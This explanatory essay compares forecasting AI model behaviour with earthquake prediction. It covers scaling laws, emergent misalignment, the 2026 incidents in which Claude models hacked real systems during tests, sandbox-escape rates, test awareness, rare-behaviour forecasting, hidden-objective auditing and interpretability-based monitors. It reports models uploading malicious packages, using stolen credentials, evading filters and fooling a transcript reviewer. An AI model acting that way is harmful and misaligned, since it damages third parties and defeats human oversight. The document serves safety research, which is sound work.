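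This formula, fitted to smaller models, predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The average error was largest on school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points.

One team built all these models in the same way. Predictions are less reliable when researchers combine results from different sources. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that benchmark scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the progress of earlier models instead of assuming a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped curve.

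Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested predictions on models released later. For each amount of computing, they estimated a score that 98 percent of models should not exceed. On four of six benchmarks, 96 to 100 percent of the next period's models stayed within the limit. On hard mathematics problems, too many newer models exceeded it, presumably because training methods had improved. In each test, they predicted only about three months ahead.

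Scaling laws are more like the Gutenberg-Richter law than the wave equation. They are curves fitted to data, not derived from an established principle like conservation of momentum, so they may fail outside the measured range. They work as well as they do because developers choose the inputs and can measure the result on thousands of similar questions.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

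A benchmark score measures a capability, which is roughly what a model can do if it tries. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) contrast capabilities with propensities, their word for dispositions. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but refuse to do so.

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that the answers reveal much about AI agents, which are models that can act on their own through tools such as a web browser. In their example, a test question says that the model's company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent at that company might see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about upgrading to a new version.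 It would have to work out for itself that it was about to be replaced and that it could do something about this.

Such a test assumes that a model's answers match what an agent would do, and that behaviour in some situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence against the first assumption is preliminary and that only experiments can settle whether it holds.

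A disposition is arguably just a pattern of behaviour, so tests would reveal it if they included every kind of situation that matters. But an agent's situation depends on its instructions, its tools, what it has read and what it has already done, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change dispositions in unintended ways. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained models that already behaved well on computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

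The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose. It therefore depended on both the flaws in the code and the apparent reason for writing them. A scaling law includes the size of the model and the amount of text, but not the purpose of the text. Someone who tested these models only on programming would have found the intended change and missed the others.

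### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth in September (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target computer and find hidden information. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

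Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later edited the record of the run to make it clearer that the systems were real, and restarted the model from there. Mythos 5 then mentioned possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence that they were real was unmistakable.

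Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model decided it was on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped only about one time in 20.

Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test that involved no configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had given it internet access on purpose (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

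Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. None of them was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether it was real. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably made the model more reckless.

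After the incidents, Anthropic measured how often its models behave recklessly in simulated scenarios. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the permitted area. In another, the model can't finish an ordinary computing task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off part of a computer where it runs.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
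|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Benchmark scores usually change gradually as models grow, but the rates for the hacking exercise vary erratically from one model to the next. Results in one scenario are also a poor guide to results in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact figures, because the program that ran the scenarios was meant to provoke bad behaviour.

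### When a model recognises a test

The simulated runs also can't show how often these models would cause harm if they believed their surroundings were real. In every hacking run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that something about its surroundings was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76 percent of its harmful runs, and in the other 24 percent it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

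Models can mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet. Anthropic suspects that training is partly responsible. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may lean towards classifying a system as simulated when the evidence is unclear. When other copies of Mythos 5 were given the same computer output without the earlier part of the run, they were much more likely to classify the system as real.

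Researchers also worry about the opposite problem, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic expects this to make testing harder as models improve. In one of its experiments, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Geophysicists don't have this problem, because a nearby seismometer doesn't change how a fault slips.

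### Forecasting rare behaviour

A safety test typically uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from tests of this size to behaviour in public use. For each test query, they estimate p, the probability that the model's response shows an unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query with a p of 1 in 10,000 will almost always look safe to someone who tries it once.

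They then look at how p rises among the riskiest queries. If Q(n) is the value of p that only one query in n reaches, then for large n

−log Q(n) = K / n^γ

where K and γ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. In powers of ten, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two-thirds. It should be 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2 percent and 1.7 percent. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although a test that tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

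Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but some missed by far more. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

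Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off, using multiple-choice questions and many different sets of background instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where none of the instructions tested had made the bad choice the more likely one. They note that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

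Seismologists do something similar when they use small earthquakes to estimate the rate of large ones. AI developers have an advantage because they can run a model 100,000 times in an afternoon to check a forecast. But Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ, as they can when attackers change their methods or people put models to new uses.

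Even a random sample of real use can leave out rare situations. Suppose that one task in a million gives an agent an impossible assignment and a connection to the real internet, and that the agent then causes harm 30 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 tasks has a 0.1 percent chance of including such a task, so a forecast based on it would almost certainly miss the danger. In 10 million tasks, the situation would come up about ten times, and the agent would cause harm in about three of them. The Japanese forecasts that left out a magnitude 9 earthquake before 2011 had the same kind of gap.

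An average over many transcripts can reveal little about how a model behaves in a particular situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But in a simulation of the situation that led to the worst incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful four times out of five.

### The argument that there is only one chance

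In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will have to get the most important case, superintelligence, right the first time. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Until it exists, researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. After that, a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to correct it. The methods must therefore work in conditions where nobody could test them.

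On the book's website, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares this with submarines, which often crashed, flooded or exploded before engineers learned to make them safe. It argues that AI researchers can't risk learning that way.

Yudkowsky adds examples from space travel in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel vapour leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes for 11 months and exploded. NASA understood the physics and chemistry, but tests on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of leakage in zero gravity. Engineers lost the Viking 1 lander in 1982 while trying to fix it. Their new battery software accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could receive no further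 corrections.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected to an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures with weaker systems. For example, a model may try to deceive people before it is good at deception. Yudkowsky agrees that such experience helps but doubts that enough of it will apply to stronger systems.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) discusses plans in which testers look for weaker abilities that should appear before dangerous ones. If the gap is small, a model could go from the weaker abilities to the dangerous ones before the next test, and the warning would come too late.

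Another objection is that having only one chance does not make failure likely. Yudkowsky's examples are all failures, and anyone who searches the past for failures will find them, just as researchers who look back at the period before a large earthquake find precursors. Viking 1 itself landed on Mars at the first attempt and worked for six years before the faulty update.

The disagreement depends on whether anything reliable carries over from the cases people can test to the one they can't. The law of motion for seismic waves holds for large earthquakes as well as small ones. Nobody has a comparable law for how AI models' dispositions change as they become more powerful. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that success with weaker models would be poor evidence of safety, but this doesn't show that the first attempt would fail.

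### Safeguards that assume bad behaviour

Just as engineers design buildings to withstand earthquakes whose timing they can't predict, AI developers can use safeguards that work even if a model behaves badly, such as cutting it off from the internet or blocking dangerous actions. Anthropic checked whether its existing safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters that block hacking in its public models would have stopped all three. A filter that checks an agent's actions one by one would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's.

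A third safeguard, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reviewer treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the reviewer flagged about 50 percent.

When the filter blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried to get around it, though only in simple ways. An earthquake does not look for the weak points in a building. The danger from AI can also grow as people study it because, as elmerdata points out, research on advanced AI generally makes the models more capable, while studying a fault does not make it stronger. However, people can choose to slow AI development, which they can't do with the movement of tectonic plates.

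People have also had many chances to improve building codes. The 1906 earthquake and the fires after it destroyed more than 28,000 buildings in San Francisco, and the city rebuilt. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake killed 63 people, owners and governments strengthened more buildings and bridges. In 2013 San Francisco required owners to strengthen wooden buildings with weak ground floors. Elmerdata argues that people can learn this way only if they get another chance, which they might not get with an uncontrolled AI system.

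After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic added monitors that stop a test if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Safeguards can improve in this way as long as each failure is limited and people notice it. A failure that disabled the safeguards or did irreversible harm might not leave a chance to improve them.

Engineers learn from disasters, but they also put model buildings on moving platforms and shake them harder than any earthquake on record. AI developers can do something similar by training a model to misbehave and checking whether their safeguards stop it. Anthropic has already trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks. In a simulation, this version attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Developers could use such a model to test a safeguard against today's methods of attack,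 but not against methods that only a more capable model would find.

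## Whether a model's dispositions can be read from its internals

The comparison between faults and AI models has a weakness. Nobody can measure the stress across a fault kilometres underground, but a developer can read every number inside an AI model, copy the model exactly and run it again. If earthquake prediction fails mainly because the fault's state can't be measured, AI models should be far easier to predict.

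A developer can calculate what a model will output next, but nobody knows a general rule for turning the numbers inside it into a description of what it would do across many situations. Researchers have begun testing methods for this on models with planted secrets, and the methods find some of the secrets some of the time.

### What the numbers give

A language model's weights are its parameters, which stay fixed after training. Its activations are the numbers it calculates from the weights and the text so far. The calculation runs through a series of layers, and the last layer gives the probabilities for the next token.

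For a single token, the state consists of the weights and the text, and the developer has both. The law connecting them to the output is arithmetic. A model therefore meets two of the three conditions for prediction, a measurable state and a known law, better than any physical system does.

Small errors can sometimes grow, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, but this depended on small details of the prompt and of the model's numerical calculations, and it seemed to stop happening on Anthropic's public service.

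A disposition covers many situations, and each run of a model shows its behavior in only one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to try.

There are endless possible earthquakes, but because the wave equation is linear, seismologists can calculate the waves one would produce by adding up the ground's responses to small pushes. A language model's response to two instructions together isn't the sum of its responses to each, so testing them separately may not reveal what it does with both. Two elastic moduli and a density describe how a piece of ordinary rock responds to every small load, but nobody has found a similarly short description of a model with 70 billion weights.

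Copying a model also has limits. To rerun it in a future situation, a developer has to know what the situation will be, and an agent's inputs depend on people and computers outside the model. The developer can simulate those people and computers, but the model may detect the simulation.

Anyone with a model's weights can measure what happens inside it, but nobody fully knows how to interpret the measurements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a model's underlying beliefs "unobservable", although they can read every activation. AI researchers are still in a better position than seismologists, who lack the measurements they need from faults, because a better theory could solve the AI problem without any new instruments.

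### An auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate an AI model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford University paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, a team had to find the one objective that explained dozens of odd habits.

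Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

The successful auditors had access to both the weights and the training data, so their success can't be credited to the weights alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the tools for reading the model's internals worked by helping auditors trace its habits back to the training data. Auditors who find documents describing the motive haven't read it from the activations. With a real model, such documents may be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible.

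### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove the need for training data. Their method uses two extra copies of the model. One turns an activation (here, the list of numbers at one layer for one token) into a few sentences of text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate. The rebuilt activations scored 0.6 to 0.8 on the R² scale used for the laboratory earthquake predictions, where 1 is perfect.

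The text can score well and still be false, because the training never checks its meaning. The researchers found false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the input itself.

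There is some evidence that the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme, the text translated from an activation before the second line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and changed related words to match. They then converted the edit back into activations and added these to the model's own. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly.

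They then repeated the auditing game with an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of the human teams. Without the training data, the agent found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it could read the translations and in less than 3 percent when it could not, even with other tools for reading internals.

So the translations helped a lot, but the agent still failed about six times in seven. Repetition would help. If each attempt has a 13 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

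1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75 percent

Someone would then have to recognise the one or two correct reports among the ten.

The test was also easier than it looks, because earlier work had located the idea of reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, and the researchers read the activations from there. Translators trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not the motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

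The researchers used the same method to look for signs that a model had recognised a test without writing that it had. They translated activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing such signs if any translation referred to a test.

| Type of transcript | Share with signs that the model recognised a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
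| Safety test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

The 4 percent false-alarm rate is a rough estimate. It comes from two transcripts out of 50, both conversations about designing tests. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 14 percent. The method also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the method less often found signs that the model recognized the test than the model wrote that it suspected one.

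The researchers also checked the method by making the prompts in 11 tests more realistic. As they had expected, the measured rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They recommend using the figures only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single planted motive is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They taught each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, and used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded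 if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which automatically gave the model many different pieces of unfinished text to continue, raised this to 58 percent without reading any activations. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped on only one of the four kinds of model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success from five internal tools |
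|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Tools can make an investigation worse by sending the agent after false leads. With one tool, some models confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent also missed good evidence. One hidden behaviour was faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. An internal tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

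The most striking success for an internal tool involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words. But the researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, and all 12 had the weaker training against confession. Some of the benefit in the first row of the table may therefore come from tuning the tools to these models. Tuning can't explain everything, because half of the 12 had learned from conversations, and the internal tools made little difference for models trained that way.

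These results don't show that conversation is always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which investigators who could not see inside the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than behaviours that arise on their own. And they caution that nobody knows which of their four kinds of model future models will most resemble.

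### Monitors and single neurons

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work inside. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed mainly for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they do write may catch fewer problems. Another is that Anthropic needs to explain incidents such as the break-ins of 2026.

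Lindsey reports that a complete account has been difficult to achieve, but that translating activations into text is turning out to be workable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Many monitors use probes, which are simple formulas applied to activations. A typical probe calculates

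score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c

where the h's are activations and the w's and c are constants that researchers fit to labelled examples. A score above some threshold raises an alarm. Probes are cheap to run, but *LatentQA* points out that an output of one number or one token limits what they can capture. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to get a high score.

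Such a monitor resembles earthquake early warning more than earthquake prediction, because it detects something that has already begun. It could stop an agent before it does much harm, which is very valuable, but it doesn't show what the model would do in a situation that hasn't come up. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the limits of many monitoring techniques are still "poorly understood".

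Other researchers have become more hopeful about understanding models piece by piece. Many had concluded that most neurons, the small units inside a model that each produce a single number, mix unrelated ideas and are therefore unreadable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

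Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated ideas to a model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they studied. In a test against random text, another model could use a neuron's description to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether it would fire in a passage.

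This is real progress, but describing one neuron accurately is far from predicting what the whole model will do. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million positive and negative outputs, so the unexplained 2 to 4 percent amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 outputs. Similarly, a seismologist who knew the friction at every point on a fault would still have to work out how slip spreads from one point to the next.

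Single neurons have helped with some safety questions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that these neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models with extra training. They also studied methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of these methods seemed only to hide the knowledge, and someone testing just the model's answers could easily miss this. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than programs trained on labelled examples.

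### Other differences between faults and models

Access to the internals isn't the only difference that affects prediction.

| | Fault | AI model | Easier to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an experiment | The next large earthquake may be a century away | Developers can run thousands of copies from the same starting point | Model |
| Changing the system | Nobody can rebuild a fault | Developers can retrain a model or restrict its access | Model |
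| Effect of being tested | None | A model may recognise the test and act differently | Fault |
| Change over time | Much the same for thousands of years | A new model may replace it within months | Fault |
| Physical limits | Stored strain and the size of the fault limit the earthquake | No conservation law limits behaviour | Fault |

Even a late diagnosis is useful because developers can change the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to the foreign language in its activations long before the answer began. This led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Developers can remove such examples and retrain the model.

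Seismologists can keep improving their map of the rock under Los Angeles for decades, but AI researchers may need a new instrument for each new model. Training a translator for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Translators seem to work on different versions of the same model, but a method tested on one family of models may not work on another.

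Conservation laws rule out many physical outcomes in advance. An earthquake, for example, can't release more energy than the rock has stored. No comparable law guarantees that a small change in a model's situation causes only a small change in its behavior. The model's computing power and permissions limit the harm it can cause, but people set those limits, and a configuration error can remove them.

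### What a successful measurement would have to show

To show that they can read a model's dispositions from its internals, researchers would have to predict its behaviour before seeing it. They would fix their method, apply it to a new model and publish what they expect the model to do. Other people would then choose the test situations, which should differ from those used to develop the method. The predictions should also beat a forecast based only on the model's past behaviour, just as forecasts based on an earthquake precursor have to beat ETAS, a statistical model that uses only past earthquakes.

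The test should include models without a planted behaviour. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have one, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

The model from the auditing game could provide a small test of this kind. It learned to act on 47 of the 52 preferences in the invented paper. An auditor who read its motive and the full list of preferences from its activations could predict that it would also act on the other five. If an ordinary model had a 10 percent chance of showing each of those five habits, independently, all five predictions would come true by luck once in 100,000 tries.

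A harder test would use dispositions nobody planted. For example, researchers could try to predict, from a new model's activations alone, how often it will do something severely harmful in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, before anyone runs the exercise. They would then have to make similar predictions for situations the model doesn't recognise as simulations.
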